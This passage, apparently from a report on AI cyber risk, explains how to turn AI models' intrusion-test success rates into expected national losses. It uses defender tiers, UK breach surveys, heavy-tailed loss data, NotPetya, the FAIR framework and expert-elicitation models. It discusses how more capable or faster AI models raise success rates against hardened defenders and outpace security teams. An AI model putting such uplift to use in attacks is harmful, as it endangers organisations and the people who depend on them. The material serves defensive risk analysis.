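| Defender tier | Organisations | Attacks per organisation | Success rate | Successes | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | 600,000 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 8,400 | $20,000 | $168 million |
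| Baseline | 300,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 3,000 | $100,000 | $300 million |
| Hardened | 90,000 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1,125 | $1 million | $1,125 million |
| Actively defended | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 100 | $20 million | $2,000 million |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | | 12,625 | | $3,593 million |

The actively defended tier accounts for under 1% of the successes but 56% of the losses. Model A, with rates of 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.00, would succeed more often (14,250 times) but cause only $0.97 billion in losses.

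An analyst can stop multiplying early, and each stopping point answers a different question.

| Question | Weight for each tier | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| If attackers tried every organisation once, what share would fall? | organisations | 69.9% | 59.3% |
| What share of a year's attacks would succeed? | organisations × attacks | 58.2% | 51.5% |
| How much would victims lose in a year? | organisations × attacks × loss | $0.97 billion | $3.59 billion |

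Someone planning a helpline for victims needs the number of successes, the share in the second row multiplied by the 24,500 attacks. An insurer needs the third row. Haigh's "some share" is a first-row figure. A looks worse in that row, although B would cost the country almost four times as much.

The last row also depends most on the tier that testers know least about. If B failed all ten test runs against active defenders, its success rate could still be as high as 31%, so its total expected loss could be anywhere from $1.6 billion to $14 billion. The same uncertainty in the unmanaged tier would barely change the total.

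### The same method in epidemiology and surveys

Epidemiologists call this kind of weighting direct standardisation. They take the death rate in each age group and apply it to a standard population, so that a difference in age doesn't look like a difference in health. For the two invented towns from earlier, a standard population with 20% of people over 65 gives a death rate of 0.96% for the first town and 0.72% for the retirement town, so the town with better doctors now has the lower rate.

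Testers could agree on a standard defender mix to compare models fairly from year to year, and it wouldn't have to match any real country. But an analyst forecasting harm in Britain needs Britain's actual mix, and has to update it as organisations improve or neglect their defences.

Survey researchers use a similar correction, post-stratification, when their sample has the wrong proportions. The main British source on defenders, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the Home Office and the government's science and technology department (DSIT), provides an example. Of the 2,112 businesses interviewed, 1,026 (49%) had identified a breach or attack, but the published figure is 43%. Large businesses report more attacks, and the researchers had deliberately interviewed more of them than a random draw would give, so they weighted the answers to match the real mix of sizes,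 sectors and regions.

Neither method can repair bad data inside a group. If the only hardened network in a test is unusually easy to break into, weighting the hardened tier correctly still gives the wrong answer.

### How many organisations are in each tier?

The breaches survey reports controls by business size, not by defender tier. It is still possible to get part of the way.

| Control | All businesses | Medium (50 to 249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
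|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to apply security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Any two-factor login requirement | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| Security monitoring tools or monitoring of users | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |

An organisation leaves the unmanaged tier only if it has prompt updates, endpoint protection and a second login factor. Only 34% of businesses have the rarest of these, so at most 34% have all three and at least 66% are unmanaged. That is slightly worse than the 60% in the invented mix. Among large businesses, 93% have up-to-date malware protection, and by the same reasoning between 27% and 44% are unmanaged. Size is therefore a poor substitute for tier, and it would be badly wrong to assume that every large company is hardened.

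These bounds depend on survey answers that don't quite match the tier definitions. A small firm whose laptops update automatically may have no update policy, and would look unmanaged when it isn't. Another may look managed because it has a policy, even though everyone there ignores it.

The survey is less useful for the higher tiers. The only network segmentation in its list of controls is separate Wi-Fi for visitors, so it can't be used to distinguish the baseline tier from the hardened one. Its monitoring figure includes any business that has a monitoring tool, even if nobody checks it at weekends. The 91% of large businesses with some monitoring is therefore an upper limit for the actively defended tier, and the true share is probably much lower.

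The survey also excludes sole traders and businesses with no IT. It equates 43% of businesses with about 612,000, which implies a total of roughly 1.4 million. The technical report for *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) criticises other surveys for missing small organisations, which form the overwhelming majority, and this survey covers them much better. But it still omits groups such as a village sports club that is neither a business nor a registered charity. It also omits government departments and NHS hospitals, and these omissions matter more for an estimate of losses.

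Sampling error is largest for large businesses, where most of the money is. With 155 of them in the sample, a figure of 70% has a margin of about seven percentage points either way, even before allowing for the weighting. The Office for Statistics Regulation complains in *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) that readers can't easily see this. It recommends that DSIT state the margin of error plainly and show the population size for each group, and anyone building tier weights needs both numbers.

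#### Certificates and audits

Certificates may be better evidence than unchecked claims because someone has reviewed the paperwork, but counting only certificates would miss most of the businesses that claim the controls. In the survey, only 5% of businesses said they held Cyber Essentials, although 24% reported controls in all five of its areas. Another 18% didn't know whether they held this or a similar certificate, even though the respondent was supposed to be the person in charge of security.

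Growth in certificates is also hard to interpret. techUK, the technology trade body, reports in its summary *NCSC Annual Review* that certifications rose by almost 20% in a year. In November 2026, the government announced a £2.4 million fund that takes 75% off the price of a new certificate for small and medium-sized firms, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026). Some firms that use the discount will improve their defences to pass, while others will already have had the controls and only wanted a cheaper certificate.

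Audits can fill some of the public-sector gap. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes independent assessments of 58 critical government IT systems, which found significant gaps in their defences. It also reports at least 228 outdated systems still in use. Independent assessments are much better evidence than a department's own account of its security. But the assessors chose critical systems rather than a random sample, and one department can own both well-defended and poorly defended systems, so the results can't go straight into the formula as a share of organisations.

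### How often do attackers try?

Estimates of exposure depend more on how an attack is defined than on which survey is used. In the 2025/2026 breaches survey, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack, 19% had been victims of a cyber crime, and 3% had been victims of a cyber crime other than phishing. The first figure includes phishing emails that employees deleted, while an intrusion test measures something much closer to the third.

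Ransomware figures can differ widely between sources. In the survey, about 1% of businesses reported ransomware, or roughly 14,000. *Over 300 UK Firms Hit by Ransomware in a Year* (Muncaster, 2026) gives 323 UK victims, using data from Report Fraud, the national reporting service. The survey asks about devices "being targeted", which can include failed attacks, while Muncaster's figure covers only successful attacks that someone reported. Only 40% of businesses that identified a breach had told anyone outside the business about their worst one. Even so, these differences may not explain a gap of more than 40 times, and an analyst who cited only one source could make the threat look huge or trivial.

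A more serious mistake is to use a breach rate as the attack rate. A survey by the insurer Hiscox found that almost one in three organisations had suffered a successful attack in the past year (Simms, 2026, *Cyber attacks hit a third of businesses globally*). That figure includes only organisations whose defences failed, so multiplying it by a tier's success rate would count the defences twice.

The analyst first has to estimate the number of attempted intrusions from the number that succeed. In an invented example, 3 in 100 baseline organisations suffer an intrusion each year and today's attackers succeed in 30% of attempts, which implies about 10 attempts a year per 100 organisations. If attackers switched to model B and made the same number of attempts, its 50% success rate would give 5 intrusions instead of 3. This calculation requires a success rate for human attackers in each tier,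 which the surveys don't measure.

Breach counts by company size have a similar limitation. Verizon's annual breach reports split cases this way, but the cases come from organisations that contribute data, and there is no matching count of all the companies that could have had a breach. Readers can therefore learn from the reports how attackers got in, but not how many attacks a typical company faces.

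Attack counts also depend on how closely organisations monitor their networks. Of large businesses, 69% identified a breach or attack, compared with 42% of micro businesses (those with fewer than ten staff). Criminals probably do prefer large companies, but large companies also have more monitoring. An unmanaged organisation may have an intruder in its network without knowing it, and so tell the interviewer that nothing happened. The survey could therefore greatly understate exposure in the weakest tier.

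Finally, the attacks counted must have reached the point where the test starts. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual review began in one of four ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote service. Zero Energy measured what happens after one of these has worked, so its success rate should be multiplied by the number of footholds attackers gain each year, which is smaller than the number of attempts.

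### Why loss surveys mislead

The last factor in the formula is the mean loss per success rather than the median, because multiplying the mean by the number of successes gives the total loss. But the breaches survey no longer publishes the mean. DSIT and the Home Office dropped it in 2026 because costs were so skewed that it wasn't a robust statistic, and because one organisation could account for so much of the total that readers might identify the organisation.

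The remaining figures make cyber attacks look cheap because most of the attacks they cover were harmless phishing emails. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and 95% of medium and large businesses with a breach put the cost at £10,000 or less. Among the medium and large businesses where the attack had an outcome, such as lost data, the 90th percentile cost was £83,600. That figure is based on only 47 businesses, too few to publish a 95th percentile.

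The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated that it cost the UK £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. That is 190,000 times the survey's £10,000. A survey of this size would almost certainly miss such a case, and if it did include one, the interviewer would ask only about the attacked company's own costs.

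Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous ones make up much of the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that one victim in a thousand loses $10 million and every other victim loses $1,000. The true mean is about $11,000. A survey of 200 victims has an 82% chance of missing the big losses, and its mean would then be $1,000. If it catches one, its mean is about $51,000. The survey's estimate will therefore be either about one-eleventh of the true mean or more than four times the true mean.

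Self-reporting adds another problem, because one mistake, such as an extra zero, could outweigh everyone else's honest answers. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft pointed out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that in a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 is enough to produce a national estimate of $10 billion. Errors don't cancel out, because a respondent can exaggerate a loss by any amount but can't report less than zero.

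Individual insurance claims are more reliable because insurers check losses before paying, but claimants aren't typical of victims. Just under half of UK businesses said they had any cyber cover, and only 10% had a specific policy. A charity told the survey's interviewers that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials. If insurers generally price that way, claims will come mostly from better-defended organisations. Claims also leave out losses below the excess and count larger losses only up to the policy limit, so they miss much of the total when losses are heavy-tailed.

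It makes sense to estimate ordinary losses from surveys and claims, and to estimate the largest losses separately from company accounts and detailed case studies. The analyst should then show how much of the total comes from the largest losses. In techUK's summary, 80 of the 1,831 attacks reported to the NCSC in a year were nationally significant. Analysts might learn more about total losses from studying those 80 than from another thousand phone interviews.

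### Attackers choose their targets

The formula treats the number of attacks per organisation as fixed, but attackers respond to what works and what pays.

Most internet users neglect their security, yet most of them escape harm in any given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), another paper by Florêncio and Herley, gives an economic explanation. An attacker who targets people in bulk can't tell in advance who is poorly protected or worth robbing, so an attack has to be profitable on average across everyone it targets. If it isn't, nobody launches it, and even users with terrible passwords are left alone.

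An AI model can change that calculation by raising the success rate or cutting the cost. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a criminal makes $2,000 from each hardened organisation he breaks into. Model A succeeds 10% of the time there, so an attempt brings in $200 on average. Model B succeeds 25% of the time and brings in $500. If a run costs $429, as the median GPT-6 Astra success on Zero Energy did, only B is worth using. At GPT-6.2 Astra's $168, both are. (The real costs of a crime also include laundering the money and the risk of prison.)

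So a small improvement in a model could raise the number of attacks on a tier from almost none to a great many. The worked example gave A and B the same 0.05 attacks per hardened organisation. If B's better returns doubled that to 0.10, B's expected loss would rise by $1.1 billion, to $4.7 billion, with no change in any test result. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, which is a reason to expect exposure to rise.

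Target choice also makes it hard to estimate the benefit of better defences. Suppose 100,000 of the invented unmanaged organisations install the baseline controls. Moving them to the baseline row of the table would raise their expected loss from $28 million to $100 million, because that row has a loss of $100,000 per success. This is wrong because installing the controls doesn't give an organisation more to lose. Each organisation has to keep its original loss per success when it changes tier. At $20,000 per success, the expected loss falls to $20 million, a saving of $8 million.

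But even that saving depends on the attackers not going elsewhere. If they redirect the same 2,000 attacks to organisations that are still unmanaged, the country saves nothing. According to techUK, the NCSC expects something like this, with organisations that have old technology and few resources falling behind and becoming more attractive targets.

States choose targets differently from criminals. A cost of $429 won't deter a state that wants to be able to switch off a power grid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) reports, citing a speech by NCSC chief executive Richard Horne, that three quarters of the 200 critical national infrastructure incidents the agency handled in a year came from states or had links to hostile ones.

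Attackers will also pick the targets where a success does the most damage. The formula then fails within a tier, because the average loss per success depends on which organisations attackers select. Suppose half of the actively defended organisations in the invented example would lose $2 million each and the other half $38 million, for an average of $20 million. If 90% of the attacks target the second half, the average loss per success is $34.4 million, and model B's 100 successes cost $3.44 billion instead of $2 billion.

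Horne argued in the same speech that security is a contest, and that treating it as a risk to control can do defenders a disservice. His criticism applies to any table with a fixed column for attacks. Analysts can at least date the column, say which attackers it covers, and calculate how much its figures would have to rise to change their conclusion.

### Shared suppliers and NotPetya

The formula also treats each victim as a separate intrusion. Many organisations depend on the same supplier, and an attacker who breaks into it may reach all of them at once.

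That happened on 27 June 2017. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses all over Ukraine used to file their taxes, and they used it to send out NotPetya. NotPetya scrambled a computer's files beyond recovery and spread to others on the same network. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, but it also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could infect even fully updated computers.

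NotPetya infected the Danish shipping company Maersk, which wasn't the intended target. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) traces the company's infection to a single computer in Odessa, where a finance executive had asked for the accounting software M.E.Doc. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

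Maersk is hard to place in the formula. Nobody chose to attack it, so its attack count for the year would be zero. The success rate for its tier, measured from outside, would have been irrelevant because the malware arrived as a routine update from a trusted supplier. The outcome depended on the defences of that supplier, a small Ukrainian software company, and on Maersk's own network segmentation once the malware was inside.

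Expected losses can be added up even when victims share a supplier, because averages add whether or not the victims are independent. But the sum leaves out breaches that come through the supplier, and a few ordinary years of data won't reveal them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one actively defended IT contractor looks after 3,000 dental practices in the baseline tier. Direct attacks with model B would breach 3,000 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 30 practices a year. The contractor faces 0.2 attacks a year with a 5% success rate, so it is breached about once in a hundred years, and all 3,000 practices are breached with it. That adds another 30 victims a year on average.

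The true average is therefore 60, twice what the formula gives. But in 99 years out of 100, an observer would see about 30 victims and $3 million of losses, and conclude that the formula was accurate. In the other year there would be about 3,000 victims and $300 million of losses, and every practice would need help from the same contractor at once.

The harm to each victim would probably also rise in such a year. A patient can go to another dentist when one practice closes for a week, but not when every practice in the region does. But a good contractor could lower the direct risk by keeping all 3,000 practices up to date, so a practice that leaves its contractor may not be any safer.

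An analyst can add the missing route as a separate line:

expected supplier loss per year = the sum, over shared suppliers, of attacks on the supplier × success rate against the supplier × customers reached × loss per customer

The success rate here can come from the supplier's own tier. The number of customers reached is harder to estimate, because few organisations know whom their suppliers depend on. In the breaches survey, 15% of businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% had looked further along the chain. Among large businesses, the figures were 48% and 24%. A review would also have to be detailed enough to find dependencies as small as Maersk's, which was one accounting program on one computer in Odessa.

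## What FAIR offers and where it does not fit

Companies can already estimate their own cyber risk with a formula much like the one for expected loss per tier. It comes from Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a model that splits cyber loss into how often it happens and how much it costs, then estimates each part as a range. The Open Group, an industry standards consortium, issued its first version in 2009 and calls its standards the "official" definition. The FAIR Institute publishes its own version, last revised in January 2025.

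### The factors and their names

The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Multiplying the averages gives:

expected loss per year = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × P(threat capability > resistance strength)

In FAIR, a threat event is an attempted attack, and a loss event is an attempt that does harm. Most of FAIR's factors have a counterpart in a table of defender tiers.

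| FAIR term | Meaning | Counterpart for a tier |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | How often attackers act against the target | Attacks per organisation |
| Threat capability | The attacker's skill, time and resources | The AI model, scaffold and budget |
| Resistance strength | The level of attacker that the defences can stop | The tier's controls |
| Susceptibility | The probability that an attempt becomes a loss | Tier success rate |
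| Loss magnitude | The cost of one loss event | Loss per success |

Some of these names have changed. According to the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Standards Update*, "susceptibility" replaces "vulnerability" and "resistance strength" replaces "difficulty". The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* keeps "vulnerability" and lists "susceptibility" as a synonym. "Susceptibility" is clearer, because most security staff use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in software, whereas in FAIR it means a probability.

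Analysts can break threat event frequency down further into how often an attacker comes across the target and how likely the attacker is to act once that happens. That likelihood depends on what the attacker expects to gain, how much effort the attack will take and the risk of getting caught. An analyst would adjust it to account for the extra attacks that a cheaper AI model makes worthwhile.

FAIR also has two labels for low risk figures that people shouldn't trust too much. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* calls a low figure "fragile" if attacks are common and a single control is stopping them. It calls the figure "unstable" if losses are rare only because attacks are rare. The village sports club is an unstable case because few attackers target it, but little would stop them if they did.

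### A Monte Carlo estimate

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each uncertain factor, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The following example, in which all figures are invented, shows how the hardened manufacturer might use one.

1. The analyst defines the loss. In this case, a criminal gang takes control of the manufacturer's network and stops its factory.
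2. The analyst chooses a distribution for each factor. Attempts follow a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counting independent events, with an average of one a year. The gang's capability has a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. The network's resistance strength has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8. The loss has a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few very large losses. Nine times out of ten it falls between $100,000 and $3.2 million, and its mean is about $1 million.
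3. The computer simulates a year. It draws the number of attempts, then a capability and a resistance strength for each one. The attempt succeeds if the capability is higher, and the computer then draws a loss.
4. The computer adds up the year's losses and starts again, perhaps 10,000 times.

The first simulated year might have no attempts, which happens about 37% of the time. The second might have one attempt, which fails because its capability of 67 is below the resistance of 83. The third might have two attempts. The first fails (58 against 79), but the second succeeds (88 against 76) and costs $640,000.

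The 10,000 simulated years would contain about 1,200 successful intrusions, and the average loss would be about $120,000 a year. But about 89% of the years would have no loss, and roughly 4% would have losses above $1 million. The main advantage of simulating the whole distribution is that it shows these bad years, since a company that could survive losing $120,000 every year might not survive one of them. Simulating more years makes the results steadier, but it can't correct a bad guess about the gang's capability.

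### Tiers as distributions of resistance strength

To use FAIR for defender tiers, the analyst gives each tier its own distribution of resistance strength. A better AI model then shifts the distribution of attacker capability upwards. If both distributions are normal and independent, a formula gives the success rate without a simulation:

success rate = Φ((attacker mean − defender mean) / √(attacker SD² + defender SD²))

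SD is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For the gang and the hardened manufacturer, the calculation is (60 − 80) / √(15² + 8²) = −20 / 17 = −1.18, and Φ(−1.18) is 0.12.

Suppose a new AI model raises the attacker's mean from 60 to 75. The table shows the effect on all four tiers, again with invented figures. The last column is calculated from unrounded rates.

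| Defender tier | Resistance strength, mean (SD) | Success, attacker mean 60 | Success, attacker mean 75 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | 30 (12) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.05-fold |
| Baseline | 50 (10) | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.3-fold |
| Hardened | 80 (8) | 0.12 | 0.38 | 3.2-fold |
| Actively defended | 90 (6) | 0.03 | 0.18 | 5.6-fold |

The same improvement in the attacker multiplies the success rate by 1.3 against baseline defenders and by 3.2 against hardened ones. The baseline rate could have risen at most about 1.4-fold, because it started at 0.71 and can't go above 1. A tester who had only baseline networks would report a modest improvement, even though the manufacturer's expected loss rose from $120,000 to $380,000 a year.

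Ratios can also exaggerate the difference between tiers. In percentage points, the increases are much closer, at 21 for the baseline tier and 26 for the hardened tier. If each tier faced the same number of attacks, the new model would add almost as many baseline victims as hardened ones.

### Whose losses count

FAIR measures risk to one organisation, called the primary stakeholder. Harm to anyone else counts only if it results in a cost to that organisation. In an example from The Open Group, criminals defraud a payment processor's customers after a breach at the processor. The customers' losses enter the analysis when they demand compensation or sue. Similarly, in a hospital's analysis, a patient who was harmed but never complained would add nothing to the total.

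Adding up FAIR estimates for every organisation in a country would therefore leave out some losses and include some costs that aren't losses to the country. Suppose, with invented figures, that a retailer has a breach. It spends $1 million on repairs, pays a $2 million fine and loses $3 million of profit to a rival. Its customers lose $4 million to fraud and get nothing back. The retailer's FAIR estimate would be $6 million. A government would leave out the fine, which it receives, and the lost profit, which the rival gains, but it would include the fraud. Its total would be $5 million, of which $4 million is missing from the retailer's estimate.

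The frequency half of FAIR doesn't have this problem. An analyst can keep it, replace the loss half with losses to everyone affected, and add up the tiers. The FAIR Institute also allows losses to be measured in terms other than money, such as the probability that a mission fails, so a health ministry could count cancelled operations.

A less obvious mismatch is in what counts as a loss event. The Open Group treats an unnoticed intrusion as a threat event, which becomes a loss event only when someone detects it. This suits a company's accounts, because a company can't respond to an intrusion it doesn't know about. But criminals might use the sports club's laptop for months to attack other people without the treasurer noticing. This would count as a success in an intrusion test but not as a loss under FAIR. Anyone who puts test results into FAIR should define the loss event as reaching the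 test's objective, whether or not the victim notices.

### Percentiles of a changing population

The scale for capability is harder to define. FAIR scores an attacker by its percentile among all attackers, and a defender by the percentile of attackers it can stop.

Suppose there are 100 attackers, ranked from weakest to strongest, and a network can stop the weakest 80. Its resistance strength is 80, and an attacker picked at random gets in 20% of the time. Then a new AI model makes all 100 attackers better without changing their order, so each keeps the same percentile. If the network can now stop only the weakest 60, the success rate has doubled to 40%. But an analyst who looks only for a change in threat capability will still calculate 20%, because the percentiles haven't changed. To get 40%, the analyst has to lower the network's resistance strength to 60, just as a network would drop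 a tier if tiers were defined by the attackers a network can withstand.

Some security specialists think a shift like this has begun. After the release of Claude Mythos, Robert Lee, Gadi Evron and Rich Mogull wrote that "capabilities that previously required nation-state resources are now becoming broadly accessible", as quoted by CyberScoop. This is a judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and reported patterns that challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how much risk they pose. The study covers only attackers Anthropic caught, but it gives analysts a reason to doubt percentiles based on skill.

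One solution is to fix the population, so that a score of 75 means, for example, "as capable as the 75th percentile of attackers in January 2025". The invented shift from 60 to 75 needs a fixed scale, since on a moving scale it would mean only that one attacker had overtaken some others. But a fixed scale has a maximum. An AI model that beat every attacker of January 2025 would score 100, and so would a more capable successor. The invented attacker with a mean of 75 already has this problem, because about 5% of its draws are above 100. An open-ended score would avoid the ceiling, but it would no longer be a percentile, and the analyst would have to explain what a point meant.

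Frequent updates also help. The FAIR Institute's *AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk* reports that moving from occasional to continuous assessments was a common theme at its 2026 European summit. But analysts have to re-rate the defenders as well as the attackers at each update, or they will repeat the mistake in the example.

### Noise, speed and the controls model

A single scale also treats every kind of ability as the same thing. In the formula above, if two AI models have the same standard deviation, the one with the higher mean does better against every tier. But the success curves of the invented models A and B cross, with A ahead against unmanaged organisations and B ahead against hardened ones. An analyst could roughly reproduce this by giving B a larger standard deviation, but that would describe B as erratic, when its advantage in the earlier example was that it was quiet. It also would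 not help predict how B would do against the hospital with old scanners and a good security team.

The Open Group notes that a network engineer may be good at technical attacks and hopeless at complex accounting fraud, and it rates defences separately against each type of attack. This separates hacking from fraud, but it does not separate noise from speed, and both matter within a single intrusion.

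The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025) goes further by grouping defences according to what they do. Prevention can work by keeping attackers away from the target, deterring them, or resisting them. Detection needs a record of the activity, someone or something that reviews the record, and the ability to recognise an attack in it. Response depends on detection. FAIR-CAM measures resistance as a probability, but it measures the gap between reviews and the delay in stopping an attacker in units of time. The analyst compares these times with the attack's "velocity", the time from the start of the event to the maximum loss.

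Suppose the hardened manufacturer, which the improved attacker breaches 38% of the time, hires a security team. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the logs capture 90% of intrusions soon after they begin. The team reviews the logs every four hours, recognises 70% of the captured intrusions, and needs another two hours to shut an attacker out. Against a slow attack, the team stops 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% of the intrusions that would have succeeded, so the success rate falls to 0.38 × 0.37, or about 14%. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy would leave this team plenty of time. But an attack that took less than two hours would always finish before the team could shut the attacker out, and the success rate would stay at 38%. A faster AI model could therefore defeat the team without being better at hiding.

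The analyst must avoid counting the defending team's benefit twice. FAIR normally treats response as reducing the size of a loss, because response begins after the loss event has started. In an intrusion test, however, a team that removes the attacker reduces the success rate. If the loss event is the attacker reaching the test's objective, anything that stops the attacker before then belongs in the success rate, and anything that helps afterwards, such as backups or insurance, belongs in the size of the loss.

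FAIR-CAM also lists new attacker abilities among the reasons a control can stop working, so analysts have a place to record the arrival of a better AI model. Someone still has to measure or guess the 90% and 70% in the example, because FAIR-CAM doesn't supply them.

### Expert estimates and measured rates

When analysts have no data, they ask experts. The Open Group recommends training experts to give ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. In one exercise, the expert chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. An expert who prefers the wheel has given too narrow a range and should widen it.

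This works best when the expert can later find out the answer. A company can check a guess about lost laptops against its records, but nobody can look up an AI model's threat capability, which the FAIR Institute calls an abstract measurement rather than an empirical one. Small disagreements between experts also matter most against strong defenders. If one expert puts the improved attacker's mean at 70 and another at 80, the invented success rate ranges from 0.87 to 0.95 for the baseline tier, but from 0.28 to 0.50 for the hardened tier. Even experts who know a test well may not be able to settle such a question, as AISI's mistaken forecast for Zero Energy showed.

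FAIR doesn't require anyone to estimate capability. Ben Rothke, who reviewed a book on the subject, describes FAIR as a taxonomy and "not a formal risk methodology". The FAIR Institute says users don't have to rely on expert estimates or work at the model's deepest layer. The Open Group accepts a direct estimate of susceptibility, as the fraction of attempts that cause a loss. A tier success rate is an estimate of that fraction if the test's starting position and objective match the scenario.

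This changes one step of the simulation. Suppose the invented model A wins 1 of 10 runs against a hardened network. If the analyst initially treats every success rate as equally likely, the 90% range for the true rate after the test is about 3% to 36%. For each simulated year, the computer draws one rate from the resulting distribution and uses it for all of that year's attacks, since an error in the estimate would affect all of them. The range now comes from test results, but it still covers only networks like the one tested.

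Measured rates don't show why an attack failed, and they can't predict how the next AI model will do. The Open Group suggests comparing capability with resistance when a company is choosing between controls, so that the analyst can estimate how much each control would add to resistance strength. The comparison can also be used to test its own assumptions. With the invented resistance strengths fixed, a measured rate of 0.38 against hardened networks implies a mean attacker capability of 75, which predicts a rate of 0.92 against baseline networks. If a test found 0.60 instead, and chance couldn't explain the gap, the analyst would know that the assumed distributions or the single scale were wrong.

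Even with measured rates, FAIR has another weakness because it assumes that its factors are independent. A better AI model can raise the success rate and attract more attacks at the same time. A Bayesian network can handle this because it is a diagram of linked factors in which the probabilities for one factor depend on the values of others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that criminals will get the new AI model this year. A hardened organisation faces 0.05 attacks a year with a 12% success rate if they don't get it, and 0.10 attacks a year with a 38% success rate if they do. Treating attack frequency and success rate as independent and multiplying their averages (0.075 × 0.25) gives about 19 successful intrusions a year per 1,000 organisations. Calculating each case separately, which keeps the link between the two factors, gives 6 without the new model and 38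 with it, for an average of 22.

A Bayesian network can also infer causes from observed outcomes. If the analyst picks one hardened organisation at random and learns that it has had a successful intrusion, the probability that criminals have the new model rises from 50% to 38 / (38 + 6), or about 86%. But every link needs its own probabilities. Without data on how criminals respond to better AI models, those would have to come from experts too.

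## Published models that turn AI test scores into estimates of harm

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, have asked experts for probabilities of this kind and put the answers into Bayesian networks. Their models convert an AI system's score on a set of test tasks into an estimated loss in dollars per year. None of the models includes the defender's strength as a variable, but they show where a tier success rate would fit in a full estimate of harm.

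### A two-hour workshop on malware

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to consider only one step of an attack, installing malware. In the scenario, a criminal gang sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, then installs malware, gains administrator rights and steals data or money. Professional forecasters had already estimated that the gang would succeed at the malware step 25% of the time without AI.

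Nine experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks attended the online workshop. They looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles that lists the fastest human team's time for each. For each of the five, they estimated the gang's chance of success if that was the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise.

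The experts' estimates were 30% to 35% for AI models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve Cybench's hardest puzzles. The two groups' estimates differed more as the puzzles got harder. The table gives the average revised estimate in each group for the first four puzzles.

| Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
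| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought that many gangs lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that solving puzzles shows little because real malware work is messier. Both groups were small. Two experts left after an hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misread the question, so group B's figures for the harder puzzles come from two people.

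The experts may have disagreed partly because they assumed different defenses. The scenario named a type of company but didn't list its security controls, and participants asked, "What level of defense is assumed?" One expert wrote that a model able to solve the 42-minute puzzle could help find unknown flaws but wouldn't help the gang get past monitoring software. Another thought the model would help the gang move around the network but might do little to help it evade defenders. Two experts who agreed about the AI model could still give different answers if one pictured a bank and the other a retailer with a small security team. Murray and colleagues concluded that risk scenarios need much more detail.

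### From one step to nine attacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the approach to whole attacks. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a way in.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the steps that must succeed, and the damage from a success.
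3. Estimate all of these for a world without useful AI.
4. Choose an indicator, such as a benchmark score, for each estimate.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change as the score rises.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The formula is close to FAIR's, with the attackers counted separately:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

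*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. Its indicators are Cybench and BountyBench, which is a set of real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

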